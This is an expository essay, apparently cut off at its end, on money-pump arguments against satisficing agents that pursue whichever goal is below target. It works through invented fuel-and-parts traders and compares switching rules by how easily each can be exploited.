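# Money pumps against agents that pursue whichever goal is below target

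## Aspiration levels, goal switching and the money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent accepts, that leaves the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational, because anyone with them would, in some possible situation, hand over money for nothing. They usually make this argument against cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

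Agents that pursue whichever goal is below target may also be vulnerable to money pumps. Many people behave this way, and so do firms, according to one influential theory of business organizations. They work on one goal until it reaches its target and then switch to another, rather than weighing all their goals at once. A trader who knows which goal such an agent is pursuing knows something about what it will give up to advance that goal. Whether the trader can use this to build a money pump depends on how the agent switches between goals, how far ahead it looks, and what it counts as a loss.

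### Good enough instead of best

The theory of agents that pursue whichever goal is below target starts with Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel memorial prize in economics. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's public recreation facilities, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. Simon (1978) recounts in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the program's objectives but quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one use to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. They could not do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar of maintenance or supervision produced, and the two men's rough ideas of it were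 incompatible. One thought of a playground as a piece of greenery in a gray city, the other as a place where children play together under adult guidance.

Simon replaced the recipe with satisficing. A person who satisfices decides how good an option ought to be, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first one that is good enough. The level at which an agent counts a goal as met is its aspiration level, or target. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon's 1955 article, gives the example of a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he needs a cut-off. This was one of Simon's replies to the objection that a seller who treats $16,000 and $25,000 as simply "satisfactory" ignores the fact that $25,000 is better.

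Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, but have no common scale for measuring them. Simon gave each option a list of pay-offs, V₁, V₂ and so on, one for each goal, and gave each goal its own aspiration level, k₁, k₂ and so on. An option is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every goal i. The test uses no weights, so a high salary cannot make up for a climate below the acceptable minimum. Simon left weights out because he thought people do not in general possess "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off".

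Aspiration levels also change, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce, though a persistent agent may respond to scarcity by searching more widely before it lowers its aspirations. Satisficing need not mean choosing badly. In his Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that choice with adapting aspiration levels might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice once search costs are included.

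The test only shows that an option is unsatisfactory if it passes on salary but fails on climate. An agent with two shortfalls must still decide which to work on first and how much worse it will let the other get in the meantime.

### One goal at a time

Richard Cyert and James March, who had worked with Simon on field studies of company decisions, addressed the order in which firms pursue their goals in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of people whose goals conflict. As Jonaityte and Warglien summarize the argument in *Attention and organizations*, these conflicts prevent a firm from arriving at any stable and consistent set of objectives, and it copes by attending to its goals in sequence. Cyert and March's example is a firm under pressure both to smooth production, by keeping the factory running at an even pace, and to satisfy customers, who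 want their orders filled as they come in. The firm can smooth production first and satisfy customers afterwards, without anyone having to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

Cyert and March called this a "quasi-resolution" of conflict, an apt term because the conflict persists, though the competing goals seldom affect the same decision. The procedures they had in mind "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension", according to a passage from their book quoted in *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations. Firms also have other ways of keeping competing goals apart, according to the review, such as leaving decisions to separate departments or keeping enough spare resources that nobody needs to fight over them. Attention shifts between goals according to their aspiration levels. When performance on a goal falls below its aspiration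 level, decision-makers look for a remedy, and once performance is back above that level, they move on to the next goal that needs attention.

The organization scholar Henrich Greve, whom the review quotes, says that decision-makers treat their goals as constraints to satisfy in some order of priority, whereas a textbook firm would trade them off against each other. This spares them mental effort and political strife, and the resulting decisions are, in his words, "easier, but possibly suboptimal". Greve and others have tested the theory on the records of actual firms. The review cautions that their work rests on the strong assumption that the order of priority is stable and uncontested within the firm.

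*Structuring the situation* (2023), an article on goals in organizations, distinguishes the goal dimension, which is what the goal is about, from the aspiration level, which is the performance below which the search for alternatives may begin. An outsider who knows only that such a firm cares about market share can't predict much about what it will do next week. It helps a good deal to also know that the firm starts to worry when its share falls below 20 percent, and that it attends to market share only when profits are in order.

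Jonaityte and Warglien note that if attention to goals is limited, shifts in attention will affect the order of preferences. For example, a firm busy smoothing production will rank a long run of one product above a rush order for an important client. A month later, with production steady and the client complaining, it may reverse that ranking. Students of organizations see this as part of how firms get by, but a decision theorist would want to know what a trader could gain from it.

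### The professor and the three contracts

The classic version of the money pump appeared in the same year as Simon's article on satisficing, and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, contributed to both. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, credit him with inspiring their story. Simon lists Dalkey among the four people with whom he had first worked out his own model, in the summer of 1952.

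Davidson and his co-authors wanted to state formal conditions that any rational ranking must satisfy, whatever it ranks, much as logic does for belief. Their first condition is transitivity, which requires that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. To defend it, they imagined a cynical department head offering a Mr. S. a choice of three jobs. Contract A would make him a full professor at $5,000 a year, contract B an associate professor at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professor at $6,000.

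Mr. S. prefers A to B, because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference between them outweighs rank. These preferences form a cycle, although each looks sensible by itself.

Davidson and colleagues give two arguments against Mr. S., and only the second involves money. They first propose that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever contract he picks, he prefers another. In the second argument, the department head sees that Mr. S. prefers B, the associate professorship, to C, and offers it to him for a small payment, since the difference must be worth something to him. Mr. S. pays $25. The department head then points out that Mr. S. prefers A, the full professorship, to B, and Mr. S. pays another $25 for it. Finally,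 the department head points out that Mr. S. prefers C to A, and offers to switch him back to C.

The story ends there. If Mr. S. pays a third time, he is back to holding contract C, the one he started with, and is $75 poorer. His final position is dominated by his first one, meaning it is worse in at least one respect he cares about and better in none. Since his preferences have not changed, the department head can offer him the same swaps again.

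Johan Gustafsson's recent *Money-Pump Arguments* retells the story with a dean who charges $20 a swap, and sets out the argument's assumptions. One is that a person who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some sum, however small, to exchange Y for X. Without it, Mr. S. could escape by never paying for anything. Another is that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. A third is that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Under these assumptions, the fault lies in the preferences, since each swap is reasonable for a man who has them.

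Whether an agent can be pumped also depends on how it approaches a series of choices. Mr. S. chooses myopically, judging each trade as if it were his last. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and takes that into account now. The standard technique is backward induction, which solves a sequence of choices from the last to the first. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even at points where it would choose otherwise without the plan. Sophisticated and resolute choice both have defenders as ways to avoid being pumped, but Gustafsson disputes both.

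### An agent with two targets

The agent below combines the two ideas and is simple enough to calculate with. It is a constructed illustration that no author in either literature proposed.

The agent owns fuel and spare parts, and its target is 10 units of each. Its holding at any moment is a pair of numbers, fuel first, so that (8, 12) means 8 units of fuel and 12 of parts. It also has some money, out of which it pays fees. An unmet goal is active when it decides which trades the agent accepts, and the agent settles which goal that is as follows:

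- If only one goal is short of its target, that goal is active.
- If both are short, fuel is active.
- If neither is short, the agent does not trade.

A switching rule specifies which goal is active and which trades the agent accepts while that goal is active. This agent accepts any trade that raises the active goal, whatever the trade does to the other goal, as long as the fee is at most 1. We call this the strict switching rule.

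The agent has a fixed order of priority and moves on when it reaches a target, much as in the theory of sequential attention. In other ways it is a caricature. Its targets stay at 10, whereas Simon's would rise and fall with experience. It is completely indifferent to the inactive goal, whereas nothing in Cyert and March requires a firm that is smoothing production to accept the loss of all its customers. It is also myopic, since it considers only the current trade.

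Suppose this agent holds (8, 12), and a trader offers it 2 units of fuel for 3 units of parts, at a fee of 1. Fuel is active and the trade raises fuel, so the agent accepts and now holds (10, 9). The trader repeats the offer on the same terms, but the agent refuses because fuel has reached its target, parts are one unit short, and the trade would reduce parts further. Its response changed because its holding changed, not because it learned anything new or revised a target.

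Mr. S.'s preferences among the three contracts stay the same throughout his dealings, and those fixed preferences form a cycle. The fuel-and-parts agent, by contrast, has no cycle in its preferences at any given moment. While fuel is the active goal, it ranks holdings by how much fuel they contain, and a ranking by a single quantity cannot be cyclic. The same is true when parts is the active goal. On the face of it, then, an argument that faults a fixed set of preferences for containing a cycle does not apply to this agent.

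Davidson and colleagues came close to this case when they answered an objection to transitivity, that somebody might with good reason rank x above y and y above z today, and z above x tomorrow. They counted x today and x tomorrow as different alternatives, so the apparent cycle does not violate transitivity. But they saw that if every choice may reflect a ranking that holds only at that moment, no series of choices could show how a person ranks three options, and Mr. S.'s choices could not show that his preferences are cyclic. They therefore thought it generally more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that characterize individuals, "or firms, families, countries", over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for them. On that view, Mr. S.'s choices are evidence of a cycle, and Davidson and colleagues would reconsider only if they learned that he had changed his mind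 about A and C after his first two choices.

Neither description quite fits the agent with two targets. It follows one rule throughout, so it has not changed its mind, and that rule is a lasting disposition if anything is. A trader needs this constancy, because it lets anyone who knows the rule work out which goal will be active after each trade. But the rule produces different rankings at different holdings, each of them transitive. So it is an open question whether a trader can lead this agent, through trades it finds acceptable when offered, back to its starting holding with less money. If so, it is also an open question whether the agent has made the professor's mistake or has just paid, each time, for what it then wanted.

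## The case that goal switching can be exploited

Using only two holdings, a trader can lead the fuel-and-parts agent through trades that return it to its starting holding with less money. The agent and the trade sequences below are invented examples.

### Paying to go back and forth

Let X be the holding (9, 11) and Y the holding (11, 9). At X the agent is one unit short of fuel and has more than enough parts, so fuel is active. The trader offers 2 units of fuel for 2 units of parts, at a fee of 1. The trade raises fuel and the fee is within the agent's limit, so the agent accepts and now holds Y. At Y it has more than enough fuel but is one unit short of parts, so parts is active. The trader offers to reverse the swap, again at a fee of 1. This raises parts from 9 to 11, so the agent accepts and is back at X.

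The agent has the same fuel and parts as before, but 2 less in money. The trader also has the same goods as before, so it can start again. An agent that begins with 100 in money will have none left after 50 rounds of this fee pump.

The trader has to choose the size of the swap carefully. At X the agent owns 20 units, exactly enough to meet both targets, and a swap of one unit for one would take it to (10, 10), where it would stop trading. The trader instead offers two units for two, which ends one shortage and creates the other. The agent would also have accepted the one-unit swap, but it takes the two-unit swap because it doesn't hold out for a better offer.

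Mr. S. had to pass through three contracts to lose his money because a cycle of strict preferences within one ranking needs at least three options. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines strictly preferring A to B as ranking A at least as high as B without also ranking B at least as high as A, so nobody can strictly prefer each of two options to the other. The fuel-and-parts agent needs only two options because its ranking changes with the option it holds. It ranks by fuel when it holds X, which puts Y ahead by 11 to 9, and by parts when it holds Y, which puts X ahead by the same margin.

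Economists have studied other cases in which a person's ranking depends on what he owns. In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden (2001) examine a theory by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a consumer judges bundles of goods by their gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as his current holding. Munro and Sugden give an example in which such a consumer can make a series of swaps that returns him to his original bundle. He starts with 1 unit of one good and 3 of another, or (1, 3). Gaining a unit of the first good is worth 12 to him, which outweighs the loss of 10 from giving up a unit of the second, so he swaps to (2, 2), and then for the same reason to (3, 1). From there, giving up two units of the first good would be a loss of 14, hardly more than the 13 for giving up one, and gaining two units of the second is worth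 17, so he swaps straight back to (1, 3).

This consumer's ranking is transitive as long as his reference point is fixed. He cycles because his reference point changes when he trades. Munro and Sugden warn that such preferences could cause "an endless pass-the-parcel circulation of goods" in markets. Their own theory rules these preferences out by requiring that if a series of willing exchanges can take someone from x to y, he does not strictly prefer x once he owns y. The agent in the fee pump violates this condition after one exchange, willingly trading X for Y and then strictly preferring X.

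They also point out that a two-bundle cycle is the opposite of how people behave in experiments. People who have just received a coffee mug tend to keep it when offered a chocolate bar in exchange, and those given the chocolate bar first tend to keep that. The fuel-and-parts agent wants to trade away each bundle as soon as it gets it. This is a fair reason to doubt that the agent resembles a typical shopper, though the people in the mug experiment were not trying to reach a target number of mugs.

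### Paying in goods

The trader can also make the agent worse off without charging a fee. Suppose the trader gives 2 units of the active good for 3 units of the other, and the agent starts at (9, 12).

| Trade | Holding before | Short of target | Active goal | Holding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 12) | fuel | fuel | (11, 9) |
| 2 | (11, 9) | parts | parts | (8, 11) |
| 3 | (8, 11) | fuel | fuel | (10, 8) |
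| 4 | (10, 8) | parts | parts | (7, 10) |
| 5 | (7, 10) | fuel | fuel | (9, 7) |
| 6 | (9, 7) | both | fuel | (11, 4) |
| 7 | (11, 4) | parts | parts | (8, 6) |
| 8 | (8, 6) | both | fuel | (10, 3) |
| 9 | (10, 3) | parts | parts | (7, 5) |
| 10 | (7, 5) | both | fuel | (9, 2) |

After ten trades the agent still has 9 units of fuel, but its parts have fallen from 12 to 2. It bought fuel six times, giving 18 parts for 12 units, and bought parts four times, giving 12 units of fuel for 8 parts. The losses stop there because the next trade requires 3 parts.

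The extra unit the trader takes each time is a fee in kind, and it also keeps the agent trading. If the first trade had been 2 units for 2, the agent would have reached (11, 10), met both targets and stopped trading. Because it gives up a third part, it ends up one part short and is willing to make the second trade.

The first holding, (9, 12), dominates the final one, (9, 2), just as Mr. S.'s first position dominated his final one. *Money-Pump Arguments* allows the payment to take any form the agent cares about, so spare parts can serve as the payment here.

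Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a similar example with fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. Alice bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, and no single exchange rate between the fruits would make all three trades sensible. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if someone's trades fit no consistent set of relative values, they could have traded differently and ended up with more fruit.

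Yudkowsky makes the same argument about a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible, with $100 million to spend. If the administrator's decisions can't be read as paying a consistent price per life, he could have saved more people by spending the same money differently. This holds even if he finds it offensive to put a price on a life. Yudkowsky allows for some inconsistency, since a good option may cost more than the administrator has left. The example applies to organizations that keep their goals separate because they have no common measure for them. Even if they can't avoid lacking one, they can still end up with less of everything they wanted.

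In the first trade of the drain, the agent gives 3 parts for 2 units of fuel. At a fixed exchange rate, this makes sense only if a unit of fuel is worth at least one and a half parts. The agent then gives 3 units of fuel for 2 parts, which makes sense only if a unit of fuel is worth at most two-thirds of a part. The rate can reasonably change, since any sensible buyer values fuel more when he is running out of it. But a sensible buyer also has an overall ranking of holdings, and to accept both trades he would have to rank (11, 9) above (9, 12), and (8, 11) above (11, 9). He would then have to rank (8, 11) above (9, 12), even though (9, 12) contains more fuel and more parts.

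### Neglect and switching

An agent that follows the strict switching rule can lose in two ways. It neglects its inactive goal, so it will give up any amount of the inactive good in a single trade. It also switches goals, so it will later pay to get back what it gave up.

Suppose an agent neglects its parts without ever switching goals, because its only goal is to have 10 units of fuel. At (9, 12) it would trade all 12 parts for 1 unit of fuel, leaving it with (10, 0). Most people would call that a terrible bargain. The trader makes a large profit, but this is not a money pump, because the agent now has enough fuel and no trader can persuade it to give any back.

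The agent with two targets would accept the same trade, giving up all 12 parts for 1 unit of fuel, and parts would then become its active goal. The trader could now offer it 1 part for all 10 units of fuel. After these two trades, an agent that started with 9 units of fuel and 12 parts would have no fuel and 1 part. It would accept the terms of both trades because it neglects whichever goal is inactive, but it would still have more fuel than it started with until it switched goals.

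*Money-Pump Arguments* reaches a related conclusion about fixed priorities under risk. Suppose you would rather have two candy bars than one, but would not accept any added chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Gustafsson shows that someone with such preferences will pay a fixed sum to remove a chance of death, however close to zero the trader makes that chance. The trader gives up very little in return, but still something, so Gustafsson calls his case against these preferences "almost" a money-pump argument.

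The fee pump isolates the effect of switching. Its swaps are even, two units for two, so the agent never loses goods on a trade. Fees are limited because an agent that neglects money might otherwise hand over everything it had for one unit of fuel, and the trader would have no need to come back. With the limit, the agent that only ever wants fuel pays 1 at X, reaches (11, 9), and never trades again. The agent with two targets makes the same first payment, but because it switches goals, it then pays another 1 to return, and so on until its money runs out.

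This assumes that fuel comes in whole units. If it didn't, the trader could sell the missing unit in a hundred parts at a fee of 1 each, and even the agent with a single goal would pay 100 for it. That agent would have paid far too much, but it would have the fuel.

### Pumps that repeat and pumps that work once

How much a trader can take also depends on whether the trader can repeat the same trades. Stuart Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, distinguishes strong from weak pumps. A strong pump returns both parties to the situation they started in, apart from the money the trader has charged, so the trader can immediately run it again, until the victim runs out of money or changes his preferences. A weak pump leaves the victim where he would have been without trading, apart from the charge, but by then something has happened that prevents an immediate repeat, such as the drawing of a lottery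 he had a ticket for. The trader can charge him only once for each such setup and then has to wait for another, which may not come.

The fee pump is strong, and it is also what Armstrong calls strict, because the agent judges every trade to be to its advantage, even after the fee. In a pump that isn't strict, the agent is indifferent to some of the trades and might not make them. The fuel-and-parts agent's loss appears only when the trades have returned it to its original holdings, less the fees.

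Armstrong proves that, under certain technical conditions, a person is immune to strong pumps if and only if his preferences are transitive. He allows people to reverse a preference when circumstances are objectively different. The fuel-and-parts agent's rankings are each transitive, and it reverses its preference between X and Y only when its holding has changed. This does not make it immune, because the proof treats all the trades in a circle as expressing one set of preferences. For this agent, the closest thing to such a set is the list of all the trades it would accept from each holding, which includes both trading X for Y and trading Y for X.

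A weak pump against the same agent might go as follows. The agent's machinery uses up one unit of fuel and one of parts every night, and the trader can visit only once a day, offering to swap two units of one good for two of the other at a fee of 1. On Monday the agent goes from (9, 11) to (11, 9). By Tuesday morning it has (10, 8). Parts is active, so the agent pays to swap back and now holds (8, 10). Without trading, it would have held the same goods on Tuesday and had 2 more in money.

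The trader can't repeat the same trades. On Wednesday morning the agent has (7, 9) and is short of both goods, so it prioritizes fuel. It will pay for a swap to (9, 7), but on Thursday it has (8, 6), still wants fuel, and refuses to give any back. To complete another round trip, the trader would have to offer larger swaps that bring fuel up to its target and keep it there overnight. This is what Armstrong means by needing a new setup.

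The ten-trade drain fits neither of his definitions, because it doesn't return the agent to any earlier situation. It depletes the agent's stock of goods and ends when too little is left. A trader could repeat it each time the agent is resupplied, so an agent with a reliable supplier might be worth more to the trader than one without.

### A fault in the agent, or bad luck?

In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz require that the exploiter have no information that the agent lacks, because losing to a better-informed trader can be just bad luck.

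The fee pump passes this test. The trader has to know the agent's holding, targets and switching rule, which are all facts about the agent, but needs no inside knowledge of fuel prices or next month's deliveries. The trader could even announce every offer in advance. An agent that applied the strict switching rule to each trade would still accept them all, because the rule depends only on its current holding and the current offer. Foresight might help the agent, but only if it stopped judging each trade as if it were the last.

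The loss in the fee pump also doesn't depend on chance, since no possible turn of events would have made going from X to Y and back worth 2. By contrast, someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has in hindsight paid for nothing, but buying it was sensible because the house might have burned down.

The loss is also hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. After two trades in the drain, the agent has gone from (9, 12) to (8, 11), and is worse off by every goal it has. This is a loss regardless of how much fuel matters relative to parts. The agent could have avoided it by refusing every trade.

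The agent can lose all its money even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose it deals with an exchange whose staff don't know its targets, and which swaps fuel and parts in lots of two, in either direction, for a commission of 1. The agent will go back and forth between X and Y, paying commission until it has no money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with a similar example, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

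Gustafsson thinks it is irrelevant that an agent may go its whole life without meeting such a trader or such an exchange. On his view there is no such thing as rational luck, because whether you are rational can't depend on the situation you happen to be in. So if someone's preferences would force him to pay for nothing in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.

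Gustafsson states this principle for preferences. The fuel-and-parts agent's preferences change with what it holds, but its switching rule stays the same, so here the principle has to be applied to the rule. The principle then counts against the whole strict rule, including its complete neglect of the inactive goal. An agent that switched goals but refused to let a met goal fall below its target would have turned down the first trade at X.

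## The case that only some switching rules can be exploited

An agent can switch between goals without being vulnerable to the fee pump. The agent in that example lost money because it let each goal fall back below target as soon as it began working on the other. Another agent might also pursue whichever goal is below target, but because it ranks all holdings in one fixed order and different trades move it up that order at different times. A trader can't lead that agent through a series of trades back to the holdings it started with. On this view, the strict switching rule is a bad rule, and its faults are weak evidence about goal switching in general.

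### Four other rules

The rules below and the offers used to test them are made-up examples. Every agent has the same two targets, each set at 10, and will pay a fee of at most 1 for a trade it accepts.

Suppose first that the agent adds up its units of each good, ignoring anything above 10, and accepts a trade only if the total rises. Under this capped-sum rule, X, the holding (9, 11), scores 9 + 10 = 19, and Y, the holding (11, 9), scores 10 + 9 = 19, so the agent will not pay to go from one to the other. At X it will pay 1 to swap one unit of parts for one of fuel, because that takes it to (10, 10), which scores 20. At Y it would pay for a unit of parts instead. The agent does pursue whichever goal is below target, but it makes both purchases according to the same ranking of holdings.

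Under the minimum rule, the agent accepts a trade only if the lower of its two amounts after the trade is greater than the lower of the two before. The lower amount is 9 at both X and Y, so this agent also refuses the two-unit swap and accepts the one-unit swap. However, an agent at (8, 8) would turn down a free unit of fuel, because the lower amount at (9, 8) is still 8. It can avoid this by comparing the higher amounts whenever the lower ones tie. An agent that does this and can buy one unit at a time will go from (6, 7) to (7, 7), then alternate between buying fuel and parts until it has 10 of each.

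The worst-goal rule sounds almost the same as the minimum rule, but the agent accepts any trade that gives it more of whichever good it has less of, whatever happens to the other. For example, an agent with 8 units of fuel and 7 parts will give up 3 units of fuel for 2 parts, which leaves it with 5 units of fuel and 9 parts. Fuel is now lower, so it will give up 4 parts for 3 units of fuel. It ends with 8 units of fuel and 5 parts, the same amount of fuel as it started with and 2 fewer parts. An agent using the minimum rule would have refused the first trade, because the lower amount drops from 7 to 5. The worst-goal agent accepts it because it considers only the good that was lower before the trade.

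Finally, the agent might put fuel first, as the strict switching rule does, but refuse any trade that would push a goal below a target it already meets. Under this constraint rule, the agent refuses the two-unit swap at X, since parts would fall from 11 to 9. It accepts the one-unit swap, which leaves it with exactly 10 parts.

The table shows how each agent responds to three sets of offers. In the first, the trader swaps 2 units of either good for 2 of the other, for a fee of 1. In the second, the trader gives 2 units of either good for 3 of the other, as in the drain. In the third, the trader will once give 2 parts for 3 units of fuel and once give 3 units of fuel for 4 parts, in whichever order the agent accepts.

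| Rule | Two for two, fee of 1, from (9, 11) | Two for three, from (9, 12) | One offer each way, from (8, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict switching | trades until its money is gone | ends at (9, 2) | ends at (8, 5) |
| Capped sum | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Minimum | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Worst goal | trades until its money is gone | ends at (2, 0) | ends at (8, 5) |
| Constraint | refuses | refuses | ends at (11, 3) |

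In the drain, an agent that attends to whichever goal is doing worst loses more than one that follows the strict switching rule. The strict agent gives fuel priority, so it stops trading while it still has 9 units of fuel. The worst-goal agent continues for 19 trades and finishes with 2 units of fuel and no parts.

The constraint agent and the strict agent respond differently to the third set of offers. Both first give 4 parts for 3 units of fuel, which leaves each with 11 units of fuel and 3 parts. The trader then offers 2 parts for 3 units of fuel. The strict agent accepts, since it now wants parts, and ends up with a holding dominated by its first one. The constraint agent refuses, because its fuel would fall to 8.

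### A quantity that rises with every trade

For each of the three rules that resist the pump, there is a quantity that depends only on the agent's holding and rises with every trade the agent accepts. After any series of trades, this quantity is higher than it was at the start. The agent therefore can't have returned to its first holding, since that would have returned the quantity to its starting value. This makes a pump that works by going in a circle impossible.

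The capped-sum agent scores a holding by its total. The minimum agent scores it by the lower amount and uses the higher amount to break ties. Neither score falls when the agent gains some of one good without losing any of the other, which also protects these agents against the drain. A holding with no more fuel and no more parts than the first one can't score higher, so the agent can't have reached it through trades that each raised its score.

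The total also limits what a trader can collect in fees. In whole units, it rises by at least 1 with each accepted trade and can't go above 20, so an agent that starts at 13 will pay for at most seven trades.

For the constraint agent, the quantity is a pair of numbers, fuel capped at 10 and parts capped at 10, taken in dictionary order. A dictionary compares words by their first letters and looks at the second letters only if the first are the same. In the same way, one pair ranks above another if its fuel number is higher, or if the fuel numbers are equal and its parts number is higher. There are three cases:

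- If fuel is short, the agent accepts only trades that raise fuel. The first number rises, so the pair rises whatever happens to parts.
- If fuel has reached 10 and parts is short, the agent accepts only trades that raise parts and leave fuel at 10 or more. The first number stays at 10 and the second rises.
- If both have reached 10, the agent does not trade.

Each accepted trade therefore moves the pair up the dictionary order, so no holding can recur. With whole units, a single number can represent this order, namely 11 times capped fuel plus capped parts. The holding (8, 7) scores 95 and (11, 3) scores 113. Gaining one unit of capped fuel adds 11, which is more than the 10 lost by giving up all 10 parts.

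If the goods were infinitely divisible, no such formula would work. Kenneth Ryder, writing for the RAND Corporation, cites the economist Gérard Debreu's observation that no real-valued function can represent a dictionary order. The argument against cycles would still hold, because it relies only on the order, in which nothing can rank above itself. But fees would no longer be limited, since a trader could sell the missing fuel in ever smaller amounts.

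If the number of possible holdings is finite, every switching rule that never leads the agent in a circle also passes the rising-quantity test. Under such a rule, there must be some holding at which the agent accepts no trade, since otherwise it could trade forever and would eventually repeat a holding. That holding gets the highest score. The same argument applied to the remaining holdings identifies one to get the next highest score, and so on until every holding has a score. Every trade the agent accepts then raises the score, though the scores may not measure anything the agent would recognize as doing well.

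Stuart Armstrong's *Post retracted* (2009) originally argued that people who follow expected utility should expect to be money-pumped. In a 2009 comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that someone with a consistent utility function over outcomes cannot be money-pumped, and he distinguished this from a utility function over changes. The strict switching rule and the worst-goal rule both evaluate changes, because they depend on whether a certain good increases. The capped-sum rule scores each holding as a whole, so it evaluates outcomes.

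### Goals as constraints

The capped-sum rule adds fuel to parts, so it needs a common measure for them. This is a drawback for anyone who starts from Simon's reasons for satisficing, because his playground officials lacked such a measure. The minimum rule needs one too, because the agent has to know which of two amounts is lower. With fuel and parts this is easy only because the example counts both in units and sets both targets at 10.

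The constraint rule doesn't require a common measure of the goals. The agent only has to know which goal comes first, whether each goal has reached its target, and whether a trade would move each goal up or down. So an agent that can't say how much fuel a spare part is worth can still avoid being pumped. Having a common measure doesn't guarantee safety, since the worst-goal agent has one and loses nearly everything.

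Some work on satisficing supports this reading. In 1955, Simon described the constraints on a choice as things that "are not themselves the objects of rational calculation". In a 1964 article on organizational goals, he argued that an acceptable course of action usually has to meet a set of requirements. People may call one of these the goal, but he thought the choice of which one was largely arbitrary. The management scholar David Van Fleet describes satisficing as reaching a satisfactory level on higher-ranking objectives before turning to lower-ranking ones. A firm that did this and ranked profits above market share would not let profits fall below target to win share, however far its share had slipped.

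The rule that protects the constraint agent also makes it miss good bargains. Suppose an agent holds (10, 2), and a trader offers it 8 parts for one unit of fuel. The trade would take it to (9, 10), one unit short of meeting both targets. The capped-sum agent would accept, since its total would rise from 12 to 19. The constraint agent refuses, because its fuel would fall below 10.

The constraint agent can also make a very bad trade. At (8, 7) neither goal has reached its target, so the agent protects neither. A trader could give it 1 unit of fuel for all 7 parts, leaving it with (9, 0). But the trader can do this only once, unless somebody restocks the agent's parts while fuel is still short. The agent gives up no fuel while fuel is short, and once fuel reaches 10, the agent will not go below that again, so the trader can never sell the parts back for the fuel and repeat the trade.

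An agent can avoid the pump without protecting parts. An agent that ranked holdings by the dictionary order would accept the two-unit swap at X, since its capped fuel would rise from 9 to 10. It would pay a fee of 1 and then refuse to swap back, because it never gives up the higher-ranked goal for the lower-ranked one. The strict switching rule, by contrast, drops fuel's priority as soon as fuel reaches its target.

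Rankings of this kind are less peculiar than they may seem, since the economist Michael Mandler shows that any complete and transitive preference can be written as a dictionary order over a list of yes-or-no criteria. In the example, the list has twenty questions: whether the agent has at least 1 unit of fuel, at least 2, and so on up to 10, then the same for parts. To compare two holdings, the agent goes down the list to the first question with different answers and takes the holding that gets the yes. Encarnacion (1981), in *The Lexicographic Consumer Theory*, found that under certain conditions some familiar results about how consumers respond to prices have counterparts for people who choose this way.

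The full constraint rule is odder than a dictionary ranking, because the agent protects both goals. It refuses to trade X for Y or Y for X, even if the trader adds a few more units of the good the agent is short of. A single ranking could explain this only if the agent were indifferent between X and Y, but then a small bonus should persuade it to trade. Yet nobody can pump it. *On money pumps* (2001) shows more generally that behavior that meets none of the standard consistency conditions can still be invulnerable to money pumps.

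That finding is consistent with *Money pumping*, where Armstrong summarizes his proofs as showing that people are vulnerable only to the extent that they deviate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for maximizing expected utility. An agent must then deviate from the axioms to be pumped, but deviating may not be enough. Armstrong's remark that using other decision theories is bad for your wealth needs qualifying, since some deviations don't make an agent lose money to pumps.

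### When the targets move

All of these rules have fixed targets. If the targets adapt, as Simon's do, a ranking built on them may change as well.

Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, imagines an idealized organization in which a boss sets aspiration levels for several objectives and a staff draws up plans to meet them. If the levels can be exceeded, the staff may use their own judgment about the surplus. If the levels are out of reach, the staff come as close as they can. Wierzbicki represents the staff's preferences by a single function that scores results against the boss's levels. While the levels stay fixed, every change the staff would choose to make raises the score, so no series of trades they would choose could bring them back to where they started. But the boss can change the levels, which changes the function.

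In an invented example, the staff hold 9 units of fuel and 11 of parts, written (9, 11), and follow the capped-sum rule with a target of 10 for each good. They pay a trader 1 to swap a unit of parts for a unit of fuel, and now hold (10, 10). The boss notices that parts have gone down and resets the targets to 9 units of fuel and 11 of parts. By the new targets, (10, 10) scores 9 + 10 = 19 and (9, 11) scores 20, so the staff pay 1 to swap back. The boss then notices that fuel has gone down and restores the original targets. The trader can repeat this for as long as the boss keeps reacting, although the staff never break their rule.

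The total still rises with every trade, but only when measured against the targets at the time of that trade. The rising-quantity test protects an agent only if the same measure applies to every trade.

### Preferences that move with what one owns

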